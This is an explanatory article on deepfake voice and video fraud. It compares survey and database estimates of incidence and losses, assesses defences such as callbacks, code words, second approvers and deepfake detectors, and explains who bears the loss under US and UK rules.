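Surveys can reach companies that never complained to anyone. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has less to gain from alarming results than most companies that run such surveys, because it sells advice to security executives rather than deepfake detectors. It surveyed 297 chief information security officers or people in equivalent posts between March and May 2026. In the previous 12 months, 41% had at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake during an employee's audio call, and 36% had one during a video call, according to *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026).

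Some companies must have had both kinds of incident, so adding the two percentages would count them twice. The share that had at least one kind is between 41% and 77%.

Gartner's survey measured exposure to deepfakes, not losses from them. Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that an attempt staff detected counts the same as one that succeeded. The survey's incidents would include an attempt like the one described in Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026). Scammers set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive of a global advertising company, then used a clone of his voice in a Microsoft Teams call to ask a senior executive to fund a new business. The executive refused and the company lost nothing.

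Older kinds of attack were more common. Among the same executives, 79% reported at least one incident of email phishing or business email compromise, and 58% reported a phone or text-message scam. Craig Porter, an analyst at Gartner, expects most attacks to keep relying on stolen passwords, weak account-recovery procedures and other familiar methods.

Gartner's better-known figure is 62%, which Doppel quotes as the share of organisations that reported a deepfake attack within a year. It comes from an earlier survey that Gartner (2025) conducted between March and May 2025 of 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The headline of Çelebi (2025), in *Sophos*, wrongly credits the figure to a different company.

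The 62% covers more than the 41%, so the difference between them doesn't show that attacks fell by a third in a year. The 62% combines audio and video calls and includes attacks on automated checks, in which a criminal uses a fake face or voice to get past biometric software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*.

The 2025 survey also asked about audio and video calls separately, and those answers are much more comparable with the 2026 ones. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) gives 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls, while ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* gives 44% and 36%. The 2026 figures were 41% and 36%. With about 300 respondents each time, a change of up to eight percentage points could be due to chance, so the surveys don't show a rise or a fall.

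The number of fake calls could still have changed, because Gartner asked whether a company had at least one incident. A company that went from one fake call to 50 would give the same answer in both years.

### The $1 million incidents

On September 28, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that three quarters of surveyed cybersecurity leaders had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and that a quarter of the victims had lost over $1 million (Palmer, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*). Both figures come from the Deepfake Readiness Index, a survey released the same day by Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, so the article doesn't independently confirm them.

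Pindrop surveyed 250 US security leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. According to its press release, published by IT Business Net as *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), 74% "have encountered or suspect a deepfake attack." The release doesn't separate confirmed attacks from suspected ones, so the 74% could include a company whose help desk refused to reset a password because the caller sounded odd.

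Nearly half of the companies that encountered or suspected an attack put their costs at $500,000 or more, and one in four reported at least $1 million from a single incident. That last group was about 46 of all 250 companies, or 18%. If 1,000 large companies had the same experience, about 185 would have had an incident that cost at least $1 million, for a total of $185 million or more. That is six times the losses reported to the FBI nationwide in 2025 as business email compromise involving AI.

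This is partly because Pindrop asked about costs, which include the response to the incident and staff time as well as stolen money. Palmer's article mentions this too, but its summary calls these costs losses. It also gives 49% as the share with losses of $500,000, but in the press release, 49% is the share of affected companies that later suffered another cyberattack, such as ransomware.

Those later attacks could account for much of the money. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to get a password from the help desk and then locks the company's files. Recovery might cost millions, and a security leader could reasonably count all of it as the cost of a deepfake. But if the company never established how the intruder got in, it is only guessing that a deepfake was involved. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists data breaches, lost revenue,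 exposure of sensitive information and stolen funds as the other consequences that companies reported. Most people would call only the stolen funds deepfake fraud.

In the survey, 37% of the security leaders also said that the damage from one deepfake attack could put a company like theirs out of business. This figure reflects how worried they are and isn't evidence that any company has closed.

### What other security companies found

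Other surveys' findings differ widely, so Pindrop's costs may not be typical. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, surveyed cybersecurity and IT leaders at mid-sized and large companies in 2025. According to ITPro's *Organizations warned of "significant lag" in deepfake protection investment*, 85% had experienced at least one deepfake attack in a year, and 55% of those had lost money, an average of $280,000. Slightly more than 5% of the companies with losses had lost over $1 million.

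Of 1,000 companies like those IRONSCALES surveyed, 850 would have had an attack, about 470 of those would have lost money, and only about 25 would have lost more than $1 million. The equivalent of that last figure in Pindrop's survey is 185, more than seven times as many. Pindrop's companies may have been larger, and its definition of cost was broader, but it isn't clear that this explains the whole gap.

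IRONSCALES called six-figure losses "now the norm" because 61% of the companies that lost money had lost over $100,000. Companies with losses that large made up about 29% of all those it surveyed.

IRONSCALES also used a broad definition of an attack. Static images and email-based attacks were the most common, each reported by 59% of respondents, followed by audio at 52%. A fake profile photo in an email could therefore count as a deepfake attack, though it has little in common with the video meeting at Arup.

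Modulate, which sells software to detect voice fraud, found much smaller costs in *The State of Voice Based Fraud 2026*, its survey of more than 150 leaders in finance and online retail. Of these, 84% had faced "sophisticated voice attacks" in the past year. About half (53%) said that a single incident costs between $5,000 and $25,000 or more. The range has no upper limit, so some incidents may have cost far more, but its lower end is a hundredth of the $500,000 that nearly half of Pindrop's affected companies reported. Many of Modulate's respondents were probably thinking of a fraudster phoning a call centre to get into one customer's account, not a fake executive ordering a transfer.

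The results also depend on who responds. Tandem polled 85 people from financial institutions during a webinar on deepfakes, and roughly one in four reported a suspected or confirmed incident. Pindrop used a similar definition but found a share about three times as large. Smaller institutions may attract fewer attacks, and an employee at a webinar may not know about every incident that a head of security would.

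| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2026 | 297 heads of security | At least one deepfake incident on a call | 41% audio, 36% video | Not in the published figures |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Any deepfake attack on staff or automated checks | 62% | Not in the published figures |
| Pindrop, 2026 | 250 US security leaders, companies with 1,000 or more staff | An attack encountered or suspected | 74% | $1 million or more for a quarter of those affected |
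| IRONSCALES, 2025 | IT and security leaders, mid-sized and large companies | Any deepfake attack, including images and emails | 85% | 55% of those affected lost money, $280,000 on average |
| Modulate, 2026 | More than 150 finance and retail leaders | A sophisticated voice attack | 84% | $5,000 to $25,000 or more per incident, according to 53% |
| Tandem, undated | 85 staff of financial institutions | An incident suspected or confirmed | About 25% | Not in the published figures |

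Pindrop, IRONSCALES and Modulate report the three highest shares of affected companies, and all three sell protection against the attacks they asked about. Even if the vendors reported their results honestly, the shares could be high because each vendor chooses its own definition and because people who worry about deepfakes may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

### Resemble AI's database

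Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and software to detect them, collects public reports of deepfakes from around the world rather than surveying companies. Its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed (2026), wrote on November 26 in *The growing problem of knowing what's real* that the company had verified over 1,500 incidents so far that year. He put the direct losses at $1.5 billion and the "reach" of the incidents at about 407.5 billion. Much of the article promotes a new Resemble product that checks recordings and images inside Microsoft's office software.

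In late September 2026, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* contained about 2,400 incidents. Losses average $1 million per incident, but hardly any incident had a loss close to that average. Most have no known loss, because the database also covers fake endorsements, political disinformation and sexual images made without consent. Only 173 incidents (7%) had a verified loss, for a total of $1.3 billion, or about $7.5 million each.

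The average loss depends on a few huge cases. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $1.28 billion across 1,567 incidents, or about $817,000 each. A single consumer fraud accounts for $700 million of that, and without it the average falls to about $370,000.

Fraud against companies made up about 6% of the $1.28 billion total, so that total is a poor guide to what deepfakes cost businesses. Resemble found 41 corporate cases in 2025, with documented losses of $74.9 million. No damage was reported in 71% of them, so about 12 cases account for all the losses. The largest cost $35 million, and the others about $40 million combined. Businesses' true losses are presumably higher, since companies try to keep such frauds quiet and, according to Resemble, many become public only through an insider.

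Resemble's totals are also hard to reconcile. The 2025 report gives consumer losses of $1.34 billion, which is more than its total for all deepfakes. In September 2026 the database total was $1.3 billion, less than the $1.5 billion that Ahmed claimed two months later for 2026 alone. The database total was also barely more than the report's total for 2025, which would leave almost no losses for the first nine months of 2026. Resemble may have removed duplicates, tightened its rules for verifying a loss or added some very large cases in the autumn.

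The company's forecast was further off. Early in 2026 it expected fraud losses to grow 4.5 times to $5.8 billion that year, according to *Deepfake Threat Report*. With about a month left in the year, it had counted roughly a quarter of that amount.

The database describes reach as "potential monthly audience", and the figure of 407.5 billion appears to add up the monthly audiences of the news outlets that reported each incident. It can't be a number of people, because it is about 50 times the world's population. If a site with 100 million monthly visitors published ten articles about deepfakes, it would add a billion to the total, even if the same people visited each time and none of them read the articles. The September reach of 643.6 billion came from about 4,800 media reports, or 134 million per report, which fits this reading because it is a plausible monthly audience for a large news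 site.

Reach therefore measures press coverage. It doesn't show how many people saw a deepfake or lost money to one. A cloned voice that fools a single bookkeeper could have a reach of billions if enough newspapers wrote about the case. In 2025, corporate fraud had the smallest reach of any category Resemble listed.

### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

People still quote the forecast Deloitte published in 2024 as though it described current losses from deepfakes. Fortune repeated the $40 billion figure in March 2026 in a passage about deepfakes of chief executives, and didn't attribute it to Deloitte in that passage.

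The forecast covers US losses to any fraud that generative AI assists, whether or not the victim is a business. To get from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by about 34% a year, which would put them at roughly $22 billion in 2025.

Estimates of AI-related losses for 2025 are far lower than the $22 billion. The FBI's figure is $893 million, about 4% of that amount. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate, which allows for unreported fraud, is $6.3 billion, less than a third of it.

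Deloitte's starting figure nearly matches the total losses from all internet crime. If Deloitte was actually projecting that total, its forecast has held up well so far, because reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025. But the forecast would then include crime that doesn't involve AI. Business email compromise made up only about 15% of the reported losses in 2025.

### Scale and trend

It is fairly certain that large companies often encounter deepfakes. In Gartner's surveys in two successive years, about four in ten heads of security reported at least one on an audio call. A deepfake can also cost a company tens of millions of dollars, as one did at Arup. Companies' total losses are much less clear. For the United States in 2025, the losses reported as business email compromise give a range of $30 million to $3.05 billion. The lower figure assumes that every victim of a deepfake mentioned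 AI and the upper figure assumes that every one of these frauds used a deepfake, neither of which is realistic.

Published cases suggest that large thefts are rare. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) combines Resemble's data with two other collections of news reports, from the AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It lists 56 cases of corporate fraud worldwide between January 2020 and September 2026, with losses of $545 million. That is less than a fifth of the losses that victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 alone. Smaller frauds seldom make the news, so there must have been many more than 56, but the unlisted ones probably cost less than the listed average of nearly $10 million.

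Surfshark separately counts 103 cases of finance and banking fraud, with losses of $1.14 billion. These cases include voice-cloned payment requests, criminals posing as a bank to its customers, and fake faces used to pass identity checks, so the total combines losses to institutions with losses to individuals.

Evidence about the trend is mixed. Pindrop says that AI-driven attacks in its own data rose 1,680%, to almost 18 times as many, between the end of 2024 and June 2026. The press release doesn't give the number of attacks at either date, and a rise from 10 to 178 would produce the same percentage. Gartner's surveys show no increase in the share of companies affected. Both could be right if criminals are making many more calls to the same companies.

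Surfshark found 809 deepfake incidents of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, 24% more than in the same period of 2025. Growth slowed from 47% in the first quarter to 3% in the third. Losses fell from about $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $972 million in the same months of 2026. Surfshark instead highlighted that losses over the 12 months to September 2026 were 55% higher than over the previous 12. That increase comes entirely from the last quarter of 2025, when losses reached $1.26 billion, as much as in the rest of that year. A few very large cases can reverse the apparent trend. Consumers lost most of the money in these totals.

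Business email compromise has continued to surge over the past three years, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). But in the FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over, losses from this fraud barely changed between 2023 and 2024, at about $382 million and $385 million, then rose 48% to $568 million in 2025. Deepfakes may have contributed to that rise, but the FBI has no AI figures from earlier years for comparison.

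Losses for 2026 will probably look larger in a year or two, because company frauds take time to become public. The New York prosecutors announced their case more than two years after the alleged scheme began.

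## Which defences stop a deepfake scam?

The most dependable defences include calling back on a known number, asking for a family code word, having a second person approve a payment and waiting before paying a new account. These can stop even a perfect voice clone because none of them depends on how the caller sounds. Most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases. Researchers have tested deepfake detectors much more thoroughly. These programs estimate whether a recording or live call is synthetic, and their results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

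### Callback checks

A callback check works because a criminal who can clone a finance chief's voice usually can't answer the finance chief's phone. It works equally well against a hacked email account or a good human mimic. JPMorganChase advises companies to confirm unusual requests through a separate trusted channel and to be wary of pressure to act at once.

Calling to verify a message fails if the criminal supplies the number. In the alleged $129 million scheme, the email to the New York investment firm named a lawyer to call, and an employee who used contact details from the same message would have reached another impostor. Max Gannon of Cofense told Markovic that people should never verify a message with any information it contains. The FBI advises people to hang up, look up the person's contact details online and call that person directly, according to the music site Taste of Country.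 A saved number is safer than one found online, because criminals can publish false ones. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* recommends calling a number you already know, then another relative if nobody answers.

People may also not call back to check, because the caller has demanded secrecy or because they don't want to seem to suspect their boss of being a fake. If a rule requires staff to call back before every payment to a new account, doing so no longer implies suspicion.

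Callbacks have exposed several of the frauds described earlier. The mother in the 2023 kidnapping scam learned that her daughter was safe by phoning her husband, and the Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, though only after the last transfer. These cases don't show how often staff remember to call. The Association for Financial Professionals' *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes cases in which small breakdowns in verification let a fraud through, so having a procedure is not enough if staff skip it on a busy day.

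### Code words and personal questions

In December 2024 the FBI (2024) advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase, and the FBI (2025) repeated the advice a year later. Someone who clones a voice from a public video doesn't learn the secret from it. The 2024 alert also tells people to look for distorted hands in videos and to listen closely to a caller's tone. This advice is weaker because people do badly in listening tests.

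A code word can fail. A frightened child may forget it, so a parent may believe an impostor who claims to have forgotten it too. A criminal might find it in a hacked message or trick a grandparent into saying it first. The credit union suggests keeping it off social media. A code word also doesn't help when the caller poses as a stranger, such as the fake vet in Gallup's interview.

A question that only the real person could answer can also expose an impostor, and it needs no preparation. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages, and then a phone call, from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Fortune (2024) reported that the messages came from an unfamiliar number and asked the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Bloomberg's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024), the executive noticed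 slight mechanical intonations and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked which book Vigna had just recommended to him, and the call ended abruptly.

The question worked against a live fake, but the executive asked it because he was already suspicious. A less attentive colleague might not have asked. An impostor who had read Vigna's messages might also have known the answer, so a callback would have been a stronger test.

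### Second approvers and payment delays

A second approver stops a fraud that has deceived only one employee. Suppose a scam would fool each of two employees 20% of the time. If they judge it independently, it fools both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second employee trusts the first, it still fools both 20% of the time. The second approver therefore needs to check the request personally, preferably with a separate callback.

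The best evidence for requiring a second approver comes from the New York investment firm, where the operations department stopped a $2.85 million transfer that another employee had already authorised. Criminals can sometimes avoid this check by asking for several payments, each too small to need a second approval. A limit on the total paid to each new account would make that harder.

Deepfake scammers usually need a payment to an account the victim has never paid before, so banks and companies can target delays at new payees. A delay gives the victim time to reflect and check, but holding Arup's first payment for a day, for example, would have helped only if someone had used that day to question it.

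Delays also affect honest customers. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026) puts fraud of all kinds at about one in 2,500 UK payments in 2025. First payments to new accounts are probably riskier than average, but most must still be genuine. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme (2026) considered a complaint from a customer whose bank had delayed his NZ$500,000 transfer to buy gold. He said the gold became more expensive because the exchange rate moved during the delay. The scheme found that the bank was entitled to refuse the payment while it checked for fraud, although the customer accepted NZ$1,500 for the way the bank had explained the delay.

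Checking the payee's name is quicker. When an Australian customer pays an account for the first time, Confirmation of Payee compares the name they entered with the one the receiving bank holds. The service covered 83 institutions and more than 143 million accounts by March 2026, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). The check could catch a mule account that a scammer has presented as a supplier's. It will not help if the scammer gives the account's real name and a reason for using it, such as that it belongs to the lawyer handling the takeover. The thousands of "risky transfers" in the association's headline were also not necessarily scams.

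The best evidence on results comes from the UK. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that losses to this kind of fraud fell by £73 million after banks became liable for refunds. The fall suggests that banks can stop more scams when they have a reason to, but a national total can't show which of their controls reduced the losses.

### What detectors look for

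A detector learns from recordings labelled genuine or fake. Older detectors measure chosen features of the sound. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares several, including formants (the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish vowels) and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Many newer detectors start with a large neural network already trained on unlabelled speech and add a smaller network that separates real from fake. They are often more accurate, but it is harder to explain to a court or a customer why they flagged a particular call.

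Both kinds look for traces of the software that made the sound and don't check who is speaking. A new voice generator may leave different traces, and a phone line may remove the ones they look for. Genuine speech can contain similar traces. According to a summary of *AUDDT*, a toolkit for testing detectors, a widely used detector often misclassified real speech as fake after enhancement software had cleaned it up. A genuine caller using noise reduction might therefore set off a false alarm.

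Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate. This is the share of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing scores 50%.

### How accurate are they?

The highest scores come from Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, a leaderboard for commercial detectors. Companies run their software on 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine, and Podonos scores the answers against labels it keeps private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, by the company's own researchers Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), reports that two Neural Defend detectors shared first place on October 29, 2026, with 99.93% accuracy, or three errors each. Thirteen of the 28 systems reached 95%, compared with two of eight in May. Nine of the ten open-source detectors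 scored between 48% and 63%, close to guessing.

The test is probably easier than a real call. The genuine clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, and some detectors may have trained on the same recordings. Companies see their score before they decide whether to publish it, so some poor results may be missing. Podonos has released versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but no results for those had appeared by the October release.

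Detectors often fail on fakes from generators that weren't in their training data. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and four were at 47% or worse. The hardest fakes to detect came from Seed-VC, a voice conversion program, and no detector had an equal error rate below 41% on them. This is worrying because fraudsters can use voice conversion on live calls.

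Converting the fakes to MP3 raised the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%. Adding white noise to the fakes seemed to make the detector more accurate, but it may just have been detecting the noise, because the dataset doesn't include noisy versions of the genuine speech.

Newer training can make detectors much more accurate. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams judged more than 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, many with added compression, music or echo. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.1%, against 42.6% for an existing detector that the organisers supplied for comparison. Most of these fakes therefore still contain traces that software can find. But the teams knew that the recordings would be distorted and had prepared for it, and a 5.1% rate still means wrongly flagging about one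 genuine recording in 20.

**Social media and unfamiliar languages.** For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake clips of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. One detector's equal error rate rose from 0.15% on a standard test to 49.4% on these clips. Retraining the same design on a different collection of voices lowered the rate to 27.7%. Language is only part of the problem. Another detector's rate was 34% on the English clips but 5% on the Hungarian ones, although some of the less common languages had few recordings.

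Other tests isolate the effect of language better. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese, then tested them in 46 languages on fakes from generators used in training. Both did worse in unfamiliar languages at first, but with longer training, the one built on a multilingual speech network did well in most of them. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) tested detectors on genuine speech with fake segments inserted. The best had an equal error rate of 0.29% in English, but all of them did considerably worse in seven languages they hadn't been trained on. Video detectors have the same weakness. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), four detectors trained on English videos lost 3% to 19% of their performance on Chinese and 10% to 13% on Spanish.

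**Phone calls.** Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic phone test. Eighty people phoned call-centre agents and played both honest customers and fraudsters, using cloning software of their choice. The researchers set the detectors to flag 1% of genuine calls. The best overall detector caught 88% of fakes fed directly into the phone, but only 76% of those played through a loudspeaker, so a criminal can make detection harder with a cheap speaker. Training on fakes that had already passed through real phone calls improved the results more than switching to a much larger model.

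Ordinary phone lines carry little sound above about 4 kHz, and some detectors depend on the higher frequencies. *SENTRY* (2026) reports 98.75% accuracy on full-quality audio and 94.75% through a simulated phone line, though the two tests used different recordings. Neural codecs, a newer form of compression, may cause worse problems. They shrink speech to a short code and rebuild it with a neural network, so even a genuine voice comes out partly synthetic. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that codec compression sharply degraded detection, even for otherwise robust detectors.

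Researchers have largely neglected live scam calls. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 389 papers on detection methods and found that 71% concerned videos of public figures. None was mainly about detecting a fake during a live conversation. Raza argues that a detector for live conversations should also compare the caller with recordings of the person they claim to be, which would tell an employee whether the caller is really their boss.

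In July 2026 Hany Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). He also said he no longer trusted his own eyes, WVXU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported. His admission that his own tools can fail is notable because he co-founded a company that sells detection. But he didn't say in the statement how often they fail, and a company that sells newer tools can also benefit from the news that older ones no longer work.

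### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Nobody knows what share of phone calls use a cloned voice, but suppose it is one in 10,000. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls, or about 105 for each fake it catches. The share of its alarms that are right is:

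95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Staff who find that more than 99 alarms in 100 are false will soon start ignoring them. The table applies the same calculation to some of the detectors in the Podonos test, using the error rates that Selvarajan and colleagues list. The detectors would probably make more errors on real calls.

| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed | False alarms per fake caught, if 1 call in 10,000 is fake |
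|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.1% | 0.0% | About 10 |
| Resemble AI (DETECT-World) | 0.7% | 0.4% | About 70 |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | About 130 |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | About 350 |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | About 640 |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | About 5,600 |

A smaller share of alarms are false if a company checks only the riskiest calls. If one in 100 calls asking for a large payment to a new account were fake, the 95% detector would flag 95 fakes and 99 genuine calls out of every 10,000, so about half of its alarms would be correct.

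Banks can also combine a detector with other warning signs. The detector flags 95% of fake calls and 1% of genuine ones, so an alarm is 95 times as likely on a fake call. If 80% of fraudulent callers but only 2% of genuine ones ask to pay a new account, that request is 40 times as likely from a fraudster. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of fraud by 3,800 (95 × 40). With one call in 10,000 fake, a call with both signs has about a 28% chance of being fraudulent, which is high enough to justify a callback but not to accuse the customer.

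A deepfake detector adds little where a company already calls back before every payment to a new account. It is more useful at a busy call centre or IT help desk, where staff can't make a second call for every request. An alarm there can prompt an extra identity check, but staff shouldn't skip a check just because there was no alarm, since a criminal may have tested the fake on commercial detectors first.

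### Measures at the source

Other defences try to prevent misuse of cloning software or to show where a recording or call came from.

Some voice-cloning services ask customers to tick a box confirming that they have the speaker's consent, but this doesn't prove that the speaker agreed. A stricter service can ask the speaker to read out a random sentence and compare the voice with the sample. This shows only that a similar voice read the sentence, so a clone made elsewhere might pass. Neither check stops someone who runs voice-cloning software on their own computer, and five of the ten speech generators in the RADAR contest were open-source.

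A watermark is a pattern, too faint for people to hear, that a generator hides in its audio so that matching software can detect it. Finding one is good evidence that a particular service made the recording, but many generators don't add watermarks and a phone line or loudspeaker may destroy them, so a missing watermark proves very little. To stop a scam, the victim's phone or bank would also have to check for the watermark during the call.

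Signed origin records help honest people show that a file is theirs. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file and signs it with a cryptographic key. The best-known standard is C2PA, which companies market as Content Credentials. A valid signature proves which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, because a camera could sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. Many websites remove these records when people upload files, and most genuine files have never had one, so a missing record isn't a sign of fraud. The records suit campaign videos and news footage better than live calls.

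Phone companies can check the number a call comes from. In the United States they use STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company signs the number and the recipient's company verifies the signature. At the highest level, the signature means that the caller's company knows the customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number. This makes it harder for a criminal to display a boss's number on an employee's screen. But the signature doesn't show who is speaking, and a criminal who rents a number legitimately can pass the check. The signature can also get lost on older phone networks.

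Scammers can avoid the phone network. The Arup criminals used a video conference, and the Ferrari impostor made contact on WhatsApp. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers over the audio of the call itself, which could in principle work on any service that carries sound. Both people would presumably need compatible software, so the method would do little against a first call from a stranger.

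### How many companies have defences?

Pogorelec reported that only 10% of the security leaders in Pindrop's September 2026 survey said their organisations had purpose-built defences against deepfakes. Pindrop sells such defences, so it gains if readers see the other 90% as unprotected. Some of those organisations may already require callbacks and second approvers, which would stop many of the same frauds without specialised software. Of the security leaders surveyed, 74% expected defences to improve faster than attacks.

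SAS, another seller of fraud software, gives a similar figure. Its *Study* (2026), based on a survey of 713 anti-fraud staff, reports in its headline that only 7% of organisations are "firmly ready". Readiness is a matter of opinion, so a cautious company with good controls might well say it isn't ready.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) found that 17% of organisations used AI to combat payments fraud. Of those, 45% reported better detection of deepfakes, which is about 8% of all the organisations surveyed. The improvement is their own impression, and they can't count the fakes that both their software and their staff missed.

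## Who bears the loss when a deepfake scam succeeds?

In the United States, someone who sends money to a scammer usually bears the loss. Federal rules require banks to refund consumers when a thief takes the money, but not when the thief persuades them to send it. Companies have less protection, and their insurance often covers only part of the loss. UK banks have had to refund most deceived consumers since October 2024.

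### Who made the payment?

Refunds for US consumers mostly depend on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from personal accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without authority and the consumer gained nothing from it.

Suppose a scammer calls a woman in her son's cloned voice and says he needs the code that her bank has just texted her. He uses the code to get into her account and sends himself $5,000. Because he started the transfer, it is unauthorised. If she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she can lose at most $50, and the bank has to refund the rest. Reporting it later raises the limit to $500, and waiting more than 60 days after the bank statement can cost her more.

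In the other version, the caller asks for bail money, and she opens her banking app and sends $5,000 herself. Because she authorised the payment, Regulation E gives her no right to a refund, and she could lose all of it. Her bank might refund her voluntarily. Since 2023, the payment network Zelle has required its banks to refund some victims of criminals who pose as a bank or government agency, but she would probably not qualify because the caller posed as her son.

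The deepfake is the same in both versions. The woman who shared the code was arguably more careless, since banks often tell customers not to share codes, but the CFPB says that negligence cannot increase a consumer's liability. Congress passed the law behind Regulation E in 1978, when card theft was a more obvious danger than phone scams.

Victims of investment scams usually have the weaker claim because they make the deposits themselves. Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, said that victims of romance scams often have no way to get their money back for the same reason.

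### Companies that wire money on a false order

Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Most company wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. If an employee authorized to make payments orders a transfer, the bank can treat it as the company's order, even if a scammer posing as the finance chief deceived the employee. The company therefore bears the loss unless it can recover the money.

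A company may bear the loss even if a criminal breaks into its account and sends the payment order. The bank can usually charge the payment to the company if they had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

Recovering money from the bank that received it is also hard. Under Article 4A, that bank can rely on the account number even if the payee's name is wrong, unless it knows that they don't match. In March 2025 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Studco Building Systems, which had paid about $559,000 into a scammer's account after a fake email from a supplier. The court overturned a judgment against the credit union that held the account because no evidence proved that the credit union actually knew about the mismatch. The rule gives a receiving bank little reason to compare names.

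### Crime and cyber insurance

Crime insurance covers stolen money and often includes a clause on "computer fraud". Insurers have argued that this clause covers hacking but not payments an employee willingly sends, and US courts have ruled both ways. In 2018 an appeals court ruled in favour of Medidata, a software company that had wired about $4.8 million. Its staff had received emails about a confidential acquisition, sent in the president's name, and a call from a supposed lawyer, much as in the alleged $129 million scheme. The court reasoned that the forged emails had manipulated Medidata's email system. A cloned voice on an ordinary phone line might not meet that test.

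The oil company Apache lost a similar case in 2016. A caller asked it to change a supplier's bank details, and an employee insisted on a written request. The criminals then emailed a letter, and staff confirmed it by calling a number the criminals had printed on it. The court held that the email was only incidental to the fraud, so the loss did not count as computer fraud.

Many insurers now sell separate cover for social engineering fraud, but its limit is often much lower than the rest of the policy's, commonly $100,000 to $250,000. A company with a $250,000 limit that lost $2.85 million, the sum the New York investment firm nearly sent, would recover less than 9% of it. Some policies also require a callback check before the payment, so the company could lose its cover if an employee skips the call.

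Cyber insurance mainly covers the costs of a break-in, such as restoring data and notifying customers. A loss like Arup's, which involved no break-in, could therefore fall outside a cyber policy unless the company had bought an extension for fraudulent transfers.

### Mandatory refunds in the UK

The UK calls these frauds authorised push payment (APP) scams. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund victims who pay through Faster Payments, the system for almost instant bank transfers. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments.

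*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned from Frontier Economics, describes how the reimbursement scheme works. The victim's bank normally has five business days to refund the money, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the payment then reimburses half of the refund. If a victim lost £5,000 and the full £100 was deducted, the victim would get £4,900 and each bank would pay £2,450.

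The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so a firm of Arup's size would not qualify. It also excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. A British victim who sent money to the fake trading platforms described earlier could therefore get no refund.

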